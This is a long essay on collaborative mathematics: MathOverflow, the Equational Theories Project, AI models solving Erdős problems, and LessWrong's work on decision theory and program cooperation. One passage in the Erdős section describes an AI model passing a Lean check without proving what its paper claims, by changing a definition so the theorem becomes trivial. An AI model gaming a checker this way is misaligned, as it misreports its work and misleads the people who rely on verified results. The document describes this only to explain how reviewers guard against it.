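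The study's findings about the numbers of contributors and readers are more useful here. The chance of a good solution stopped rising once about two people had contributed, and the total score of the answers levelled off at about five. Larger audiences also helped, partly by producing more contributors. About half of the audience effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number of contributors, which they suggest is because a larger audience is more likely to include someone with the right expertise. If they are right, an open question-and-answer site benefits from many readers even though only a few of them need to write anything.

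### AI models as an alternative

Stack Overflow, the site MathOverflow was modelled on, has lost most of its activity. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports a fall from 17,938 new questions in December 2024 to 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3 percent below the March 2014 peak. Many programmers now ask an AI assistant in their code editors instead, though Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. These figures are only a rough guide to MathOverflow, where questions are more specialised and users often know each other professionally.

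However, mathematicians now take the same kinds of question to AI models. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking models for references, explanations of unfamiliar mathematics, counterexamples and proofs. People asked for much the same things in the group theory sample. Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, writes that the best models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field and neighbouring ones, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. MathOverflow succeeded largely by finding someone who happened to know the relevant fact, and a model with knowledge of most of the published literature can often supply that fact without the wait.

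Some mathematicians also use models to criticize arguments. When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

MathOverflow still offers some things that a model's knowledge of the literature does not. Users post unpublished knowledge, such as why people abandoned a particular approach. They also find collaborators. Morrison and a colleague once posted two questions about number theory, a subject Morrison knew nothing about, and wrote a paper with a mathematician who was interested in the questions. People who never asked a question can also use its public answer. In 42 percent of the citations that Tausczik examined, none of the citing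 article's authors had asked the question.

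## The Equational Theories Project and the Erdős problems site: collaboration with machine checking

MathOverflow's rules keep each question small, but one question there inspired the Equational Theories Project. In July 2023 a user asked whether any algebraic law falls between two others in strength, and in September 2024 Tao launched the project to answer some 22 million questions of the same kind. Participants entered their proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a machine can check, so nobody had to take a stranger's proof on trust or spend days reading it.

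### Twenty-two million yes-or-no questions

The project concerns operations that combine any two members of a set into a member of the same set, as addition does with whole numbers. These operations need not follow any of the usual rules of arithmetic. A law is an equation that holds whichever members its letters stand for, such as the commutative law, *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

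Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, count 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Their goal was to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first law implies the second.

Showing that one law implies another requires a proof. For example, the law *x* ∘ *x* = *y* ∘ *z* implies the commutative law, because *a* ∘ *b* and *b* ∘ *a* must both equal *a* ∘ *a*. Refuting an implication requires an operation that obeys the first law but breaks the second. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, shows that *x* ∘ *x* = *x* does not imply the commutative law by using the set {0, 1} with the rule that *a* ∘ *b* is always *a*. Then 0 ∘ 0 = 0 and 1 ∘ 1 = 1, as the first law requires, but 0 ∘ 1 is 0 and 1 ∘ 0 is 1.

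Programs settled most of the pairs. Participants used a computer to check all of the roughly 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four members. An operation refutes every implication from a law it obeys to a law it breaks, so 524 operations were enough to refute more than 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. For the true implications, participants relied mainly on automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third, so only 10,657 of the 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

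By 16 October 2024 only 362 answers were still missing. Finding those and completing the Lean proofs took another six months, until 14 April 2025.

### How strangers could contribute

In the polymath projects, people such as Gowers and Tao read the comments and decided which ideas deserved attention. No moderator could do that for the 22 million statements in the Equational Theories Project. Its organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review shared code. Contributors claimed a task by commenting on it and could give it back if they got stuck. A script ensured that only one person held each task at a time. Tao had recorded these claims by hand in an earlier Lean project, which took a lot of time. Lean automatically checked each submitted proof, and a reviewer also looked at it before it joined the shared collection.

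Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of inference, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. More than fifty people contributed to the Equational Theories Project, compared with the dozen or two active participants that Tao estimated for Polymath8. Seven of the project paper's 34 authors list themselves as unaffiliated. Contributors could work on a few implications with one technique without following the rest of the project, and many tasks required only some familiarity with abstract algebra.

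Machine checking also caught mistakes. One common technique was to build an infinite operation one value at a time, with rules to keep later values from contradicting earlier ones. People who verified these constructions by hand often missed special cases. Automated provers and Lean revealed gaps in their arguments, and fixing some of these gaps required major changes.

Machine checking changed whom the participants had to trust. A valid proof is useless if the theorem is stated wrongly in Lean, so the maintainers had to review the definitions and statements themselves. They also banned shortcuts that relied on code outside Lean's kernel. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers' role to that of the senior scientists in a large experiment, who need to understand the big picture. Most contributors did not need that understanding, whereas Gowers had found that even small contributions to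 Polymath1 required it.

The kernel can have bugs too. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and links to two reports on such bugs from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several programs. The AI model Claude, under close human supervision, wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent.

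### Cases that needed new ideas

Some pairs of laws cannot be told apart on any finite set. One such pair is

- *x* = (*x* ∘ *y*) ∘ ((*x* ∘ *y*) ∘ *y*)
- *x* = (*x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *y*)) ∘ *y*

On a finite set, every operation that obeys one of these laws also obeys the other, so searching through finite tables could never show that they differ. The participants found an operation on the integers that obeys one but not the other. In this operation, *x* ∘ *y* is the integer one step from *x* in the direction away from *y*, or *x* itself if the two are equal.

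When *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, 0 ∘ 1 = −1. For the first law, −1 ∘ 1 = −2 and −1 ∘ −2 = 0, which is *x*. The same cancellation works for every other pair of integers. For the second law, 0 ∘ −1 = 1 and 1 ∘ 1 = 1, which is not *x*, so the first law does not imply the second.

Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest case was showing that *x* = (*y* ∘ *y*) ∘ ((*y* ∘ *x*) ∘ *y*) does not imply *x* = *x* ∘ ((*x* ∘ *x*) ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*)). Participants took several months to find a proof and write it in Lean. Several people contributed to the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. Someone who joined the project later introduced a useful theory that the first participants had not known, which is the benefit Gowers expected from varied knowledge.

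The language models publicly available at the time helped write code to display the results, but rarely suggested anything useful on the difficult cases. Much of this work no longer needs many contributors. In a 2026 contest on problems of this kind, Kissas's program solved 199 of 200 and produced a Lean proof for each answer, though it had limited success with infinite counterexamples.

The problem was solved in April 2025, by the standard used for the polymath projects. The participants had also added a second goal, to answer the same questions for finite sets only. When the paper appeared in December, one implication for finite sets and its mirror image were still open.

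The project supports Nielsen's view that better organisation can bring in more people. But its organisers chose the problem because it suited a crowd with computers. The problem was precisely stated and divided into millions of parts, with easy cases for newcomers and a public count of what remained. So the project is much better evidence about problems of that kind than about a single hard problem that nobody knows how to divide.

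Speed may also have had a drawback. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed some more interesting human proofs by using automated provers early. For one law, they developed a sophisticated theory and later found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They would not have developed the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

### The Erdős problems site

Erdős, whose discrepancy problem stalled Polymath5, left thousands of other questions in more than a thousand papers. In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He did this small-scale conceptual work himself, before most of the site's contributors arrived.

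Each problem has its own page with a statement, a status and references. "Open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. Bloom warns that the literature may already contain one, and asks readers to search it before putting much effort into a problem. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, some because people found or verified older proofs.

Bloom added a comment feature to the Erdős problems site in August 2025, and strangers began to work together. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who worked for a customer service company and had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn convinced him that the argument was correct. They didn't need Lean or a moderator because the argument was short and both could follow it.

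Soon afterwards, people began giving the problems to AI models in batches. The table separates new proofs from answers already in the literature.

| Date | Problem | Who found the answer | New or old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 333 | Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, with an AI model | Old: Erdős had answered it in 1977 |
| Jan 2026 | 728 | Barreto and Price, with GPT-5.2 Pro | New |
| Jan 2026 | 13 problems | A team led by Google DeepMind, with Gemini | Four new, nine old |
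| May 2026 | 1196 | Price, with GPT-5.4 Pro | New |
| May 2026 | 90, the unit distance problem | An unreleased OpenAI model | New |

Barreto was an undergraduate and Price had left college without a degree. On Christmas morning they announced their answer to problem 333 as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed to a paper by Erdős that already contained the result. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether the result is new, so readers who knew the literature had to catch the mistake.

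For problem 1196, Price gave the model only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify such answers. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could, so the community's role in this case was to check an idea that came from the AI. Price and Barreto both became coauthors of the resulting paper, with Tao and others.

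The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjectured limit, but the model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to a leading journal, he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation".

Totals can hide how much these solutions differ. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom find that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Bloom adds that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions made only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He considers the unit distance problem and two others exceptions,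 because they were famous and many people had worked on them.

To get a fairer measure, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he judged important. Each AI model had one attempt, limited to $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

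One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller than that of {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

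### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover roughly one in eleven.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error. People or other AI models still have to find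 any mistakes in the 400 or so manuscripts without Lean code.

Even where there is Lean code, Xena advises readers to test it first if an AI model wrote it. In mid-November nobody had yet done so systematically for the October release. Such tests matter because a model can satisfy the checker without proving what its paper describes, for example by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against this by accepting a proof only if its statement and all the definitions behind it exactly matched their own trusted copy.

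### What is left for people

Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped working on them once AI models began to solve them. Van Doorn continues, but credits AI with many of the ideas in his recent papers. He simplifies and generalises the models' proofs to make them easier to read, and says that strangers now write to him with ideas and ask him to work with them.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the difficulty moves to checking and understanding them. Lean can easily do part of the checking, but someone still has to understand the result. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to judge a proof now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Lean could show which of these are correct, but that would not make anyone want to read them. Bloom wrote informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions,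 and found that one became more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He regards these explanations as placeholders until experts have properly digested the proofs. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI likewise called its October release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

People also still choose most of the questions. AI companies could test their models on hundreds of Erdős problems because Bloom had collected them and made them precise. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is the harder part in much of mathematics. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. AI models' success on Bloom's list is therefore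 little evidence of how good they are at asking questions now, though they may get better at it.

The same applies to definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI, but warns that translating mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage if done poorly. In a small example from the Equational Theories Project, participants developed their own theory of a standard object before noticing that Lean's shared library already had one, and by then switching no longer seemed worth the effort. A community that builds on a badly chosen definition may have to keep using it for a long time.

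### What Lean cannot check

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions express what somebody meant. This is a problem even in ordinary mathematics. Problem 741, which DeepMind's agent worked on, uses the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set, as *N* grows. That share may never settle on one value. A definition can require it to settle, or use the highest level it keeps returning to, or the lowest. The agent disproved the claim under the first definition and proved it under the second, and the third case is still open. Both results passed the check in Lean, but that doesn't show which definition Erdős meant.

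The wording of a problem can also change after someone has translated it into Lean. In September 2025 Tao noted that his database recorded when the Lean version of each Erdős problem had last changed, but not when Bloom had last edited the original (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Bloom added that date the next day. People can use it to see when to compare the two versions, but they still have to judge whether the versions mean the same thing.

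Mathematicians can usually list the possible readings of an Erdős problem and settle each one. Defining what an AI system knows is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of candidate definitions. Someone could formalize in Lean a definition under which a photograph of a chessboard counts as knowing the best move, then prove theorems about it. Lean would verify the proofs without detecting the flaw in the definition.

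## Decision theory on LessWrong since 2009

In the first weeks after LessWrong opened, its users began discussing how an agent should choose when others can predict its reasoning or run a copy of it. This question belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. It is a conceptual problem that no proof checker could have settled, because people who agree on all the facts and calculations can still disagree about which choice is rational. It interested people who worried about AI because an AI system is a program, and anyone who has a program can copy it or work out what it will do. LessWrong users have now discussed the question for 17 years, much longer than any polymath project lasted.

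### Counterfactual mugging

Philosophers already had a puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem. A player can take both an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, the dominant view, evaluates an act by its effects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so the theory recommends taking both, and players who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, evaluates an act by what is likely to happen given that one does it. It recommends taking only the closed box, since most people who do so become millionaires.

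In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a harder puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks the player for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid the player $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the player would hand over the $100 after tails. The player learns all this after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

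A player who updates on the coin landing tails should refuse to pay, because paying then loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, however, the best policy was to pay, since paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which one a player who already knows that the coin landed tails should use.

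According to *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), Nesov's post stirred up "the biggest hornet's nest" the writer had seen on the site. One commenter invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The objection is that if No-mega is as likely as Omega, there is no reason to prepare for Omega. Another commenter calculated when a player who may meet either should plan to pay. If the chance of meeting No-mega is *p*, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better as long as *p* is below about 33 percent. (The commenter got 31 percent by making the payment a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) The objection matters less for Nesov's puzzle, where Omega has already appeared.

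The case for paying looks stronger in a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, while people who never pay get nothing. This is a good reason to want to be someone who pays, but a critic can still deny that it makes paying rational once the coin has landed.

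### Choosing a policy in advance

Yudkowsky had mentioned his own "timeless decision theory", meant to handle such puzzles, but he had not published it, and one commenter complained that nobody could make sense of the references to it. Rather than wait, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, aiming to "synthesize some of the ideas discussed in this forum" with a few of his own. The result became known as updateless decision theory.

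Dai treats the agent as a program *S*, whose input is everything the agent remembers and observes and whose output is its decision. The world is a larger program that runs *S* wherever the agent, a copy of it, or an exact prediction of it occurs. For each possible output, the agent works out how the whole world would run if *S* returned it, and it chooses the output with the best expected result. It never discards the possibilities that its observations rule out.

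Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the agent refuses to pay, it ends with $100 however the coin lands. If it pays, it ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly, as long as deciding to pay raises Omega's probability of predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

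An agent that never updates can still learn, because its policy can prescribe different outputs for different inputs. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent sees balls drawn one at a time and has to give the probability that the next is red. The policy with the best average score gives 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as ordinary updating would.

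Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky outlined his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in reply to a question from Dai. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent runs the same computation, so the agent takes only the closed box. But the agent still updates on its observations.

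The table follows the definitions in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of an act | Take both boxes | Refuse |
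| Evidential | How things are likely to go, given the act | Take the closed box | Refuse |
| Timeless | The output of its computation everywhere, given its observations | Take the closed box | Refuse |
| Updateless | A policy, as judged before any observations | Take the closed box | Pay |

Even the table hides a disagreement, because LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls the timeless theory's answer to the mugging undefined.

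Dai's first version also had a flaw, which he corrected in February 2010. The agent chose its output for each input separately. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2 and win a prize only if their outputs differ. If they choose separately, they have no way to settle which copy should give which output. The corrected agent chooses a complete list of outputs, one for every possible input, then looks up the input it received. McAllister (2011) put this into a formula in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. For each possible list *f*, the agent adds up *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over every course of events *E*, where *U* is how much the agent values *E* and *M* is how likely *E* is if the agent follows *f*. It adopts the list with the highest total.

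The formula was incomplete because nobody had a general way to calculate *M*. An agent would need to know how events elsewhere, including those inside other people's predictions, depend on what its program returns. Dai had assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and admitted that it stood in for an unsolved problem. He wrote that translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs was also unsolved.

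### Public threads and small groups

Dai later gave open discussion much of the credit. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he wrote that his best ideas had come from commenting on mailing lists and forums, and that updateless decision theory combined partial ideas already in circulation. His 2009 post supports this account. He also warned that he might be "an extreme outlier" in how little effort commenting took him. Commenters settled other puzzles too. A contributor to *Original Research on Less Wrong* (2012) cited Dai's analysis of the absent-minded driver, a problem about a motorist who cannot tell two exits apart.

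By then, some of the work had moved to a mailing list with fewer members. Around 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, shared an example of that work in *Example decision theory problem*. Gary Drescher had devised the problem in April 2010 from cases that Dai and others had discussed. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with far more computing power than the predictor has. It simulates the predictor, learns what is in the closed box, treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent but can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty, whereas a less powerful agent might have won the million dollars.

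Slepnev asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights needed for such problems, or whether the list's members should "keep working as a small clique". One respondent favoured the forum, partly because weeks could pass between emails on the list. By May 2014 the list was dormant, according to a comment on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*. Moving to a private list therefore did not keep people working.

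The forum was also slow to find existing research. In 2012 Slepnev learned by accident that economists and computer scientists already studied one of its main topics, cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. He and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had searched the literature and missed this work because they did not know to look for "program equilibrium", as Slepnev recounts in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*. A commenter also pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported an earlier version of Nesov's puzzle by someone named Korff in 2007. On MathOverflow, a reader would probably have supplied such references within hours. An open forum can draw only on what its readers know, and few specialists in these subjects seem to have been reading LessWrong.

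### A theorem about cooperation

One part of the problem could be stated exactly, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each. In another version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it moves, and the question is whether such programs can cooperate safely.

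Since the 1980s researchers had known of a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, neither ever finishes.

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev suggested that programs could search for proofs about each other instead. He thought he could prove that two such programs would cooperate, but he had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned that the proof was "probably wrong or incomplete". Readers checked the proof and it held up. Their votes were less reliable. One reader noticed that mistaken criticisms were at first scoring higher than the accurate replies to them.

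Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give the full argument in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and credit the result to Slepnev. They call the program FairBot. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If everything provable from the axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

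When FairBot meets another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs. The formula □φ means "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem states that if a system containing Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true), then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can already prove. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems harmless, and one would expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every φ. If φ is 0 = 1, for example, □φ → φ means that the system is free of contradiction, and a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

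Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A*. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). Anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each one.
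4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as φ.

There is a proof that each FairBot cooperates, so both cooperate. No matching argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot defects only when no proof exists, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a statement has no proof, because that would also prove that its own axioms are free of contradiction. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of axioms, as long as these systems share enough logic for the argument.

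One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues compare this to making concessions to a cold virus because it did not mutate into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but proving this requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a system with that assumption added as an axiom. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

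### What made this part solvable

Unlike FairBot, PrudentBot came from a small group, at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. LaVictoire described how they found it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, his LessWrong announcement of the paper that June. He had earlier posted a program called Masquerade that did almost everything he wanted but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until two members, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software that calculated the outcome of a match between any two reasonably simple programs of this kind. Participants could then test an idea immediately, much as Polymath8 participants could see whether their bound had fallen.

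The payoffs, the programs and the rules of proof all had accepted definitions, so readers could check the theorem without agreeing on what rationality is. Anyone who found the conclusion implausible could look for a mistake in the five lines of the proof. By the standard used for the polymath projects, the problem of robust cooperation was solved by 2014, because the paper gave programs with the required properties and proved that they work. One person published the decisive idea in a public post, and several people meeting in person improved it.

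Those programs may search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In 2012 Slepnev had posted a draft that limited the search, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, and a commenter found that it made unstated assumptions about how long the proofs would be. Barasz and colleagues said that logicians already had the tools for the limited case, but did not work it out themselves. Andrew Critch did so in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and he needed a new result in logic to do it.

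Researchers who had no part in the 2014 paper have since taken up the subject. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld studied whether different robust programs cooperate with one another. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine-learning paper, reproduces the FairBot proof. Programs written in practice have used cruder methods. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament for such programs in which many entrants looked for a piece of text in the opponent's code that signalled cooperation.

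Even in this exact setting, the group could not find a useful definition of the best program. For any two programs of the kind it studied that behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. That third program may be one that no sensible designer would submit, such as TrollBot, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### What is still unsettled

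Dai returned to the subject in 2023 with *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is his updateless decision theory). He listed seven major problems, knew of no definitive solution to any of them, and was "really not sure" that the theory was on the right track. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then.

One of the seven is how to define logical counterfactuals, or what would follow if a program returned something other than its actual output. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and its program takes the $5. In ordinary logic, "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the program takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true, because the program doesn't take the $10. An agent that relied on such statements could make the worse choice and take the $5. The hard part is finding a general definition that gives the right answer even when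 the consequences are less obvious than they are here. Slepnev had listed a version of this problem among the theory's open problems in 2012.

Another difficulty arises if Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, someone may think both cases equally likely. The calculation then shows that one was mathematically impossible. Should an updateless agent still pay for a reward in an impossible case? If so, how much arithmetic should it pretend not to know? In the 2021 exchange, Abram Demski of MIRI called choosing this starting state of knowledge a basic problem for the theory. He also thought it reasonable to believe that updatelessness was doomed and that researchers would need another justification for paying.

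Bargaining between updateless agents is also unclear. Suppose two of them can divide $100 if they agree on how. If one firmly commits to demanding $90, the other must choose between $10 and nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit before working out what the other will do, but if both demand $90, they get nothing. Löb's theorem doesn't solve this problem. Barasz and colleagues found that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems but don't resolve them.

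Another case on Dai's list weakens one of the main arguments for the theory, that agents of other kinds would want to adopt it. Suppose 90 updateless and 10 causal agents meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs above, and no agent can tell which kind its opponent is. The updateless agents cooperate, since most of their opponents reason as they do, and average about 1.8. The causal agents defect and average about 2.8, so they have no reason to change.

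One commenter replied that any small group whose members care only about each other could exploit a larger one in this way, so the example is about group size and values. Dai answered that the two theories are not interchangeable here, because if 10 updateless agents met 90 causal ones, everybody would defect and the minority would gain nothing. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, argued that no theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock "wins". She thought recent progress supported the intuition behind Dai's theory, though while answering his questions she found that some of her earlier claims in the thread were wrong. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

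Researchers have made progress on some of them. MIRI researchers developed logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and so address part of what Dai had left to "mathematical intuition". But according to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, when MIRI moved from agents that search for proofs to agents that use probabilities, it lost the argument from Löb's theorem that had made FairBots cooperate.

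The wider question of how such agents should choose is therefore still unsolved in late 2026. In the 2021 exchange, Demski thought that nearly everyone who had considered the question carefully agreed that an agent should choose as though it also controlled the agents that sufficiently resemble it, but he called updatelessness and the treatment of counterfactuals "live debates". Even the agreed point is hard to apply to people, who cannot inspect their own source code. When Nick Beckstead, one of the philosophers, asked how many extra votes a person's decision to vote brings to a candidate, Demski suggested estimating how strongly other people's decisions correlate with one's own, after setting aside "some" of what one knows, but did not specify how much to set aside.

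### The philosophers' objection

In 2017 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares presented the forum's approach to philosophers in a paper, calling it functional decision theory. Dai declined to be a coauthor. Soares recalled that this was partly because Dai disagreed with the paper's treatment of counterfactuals.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so Schwarz calls that the rational choice. He grants that people who would take only one box are much more likely to find a million in it, but in his view the predictor is rewarding them for being irrational. Similarly, someone known to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer may never be threatened, but if a threat comes anyway, refusing to pay still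 ruins him.

The forum's side has two main answers. The first is to measure rationality by how well an agent does, and agents that follow the updateless policy do better on average across the situations they might face. Schwarz could accept the arithmetic and still ask why someone already in one of those situations should care about the average. The second is that an agent can identify with an algorithm instead of a physical object, so it is not only the person in the room. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued in the 2021 exchange that most decision theorists had not considered this. An agent that identifies with its algorithm has a stake in what the predictor's copy decides. This explains the advice in Newcomb's problem well, but it helps less with the mugging, where the agent knows that it cannot get the reward.

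Philosophers are divided. Joe Carlsmith, who also took part in the exchange, has since argued that people can in some sense control events they do not cause. His main example is two identical programs in separate rooms, each of which can be sure the other will do whatever it does.

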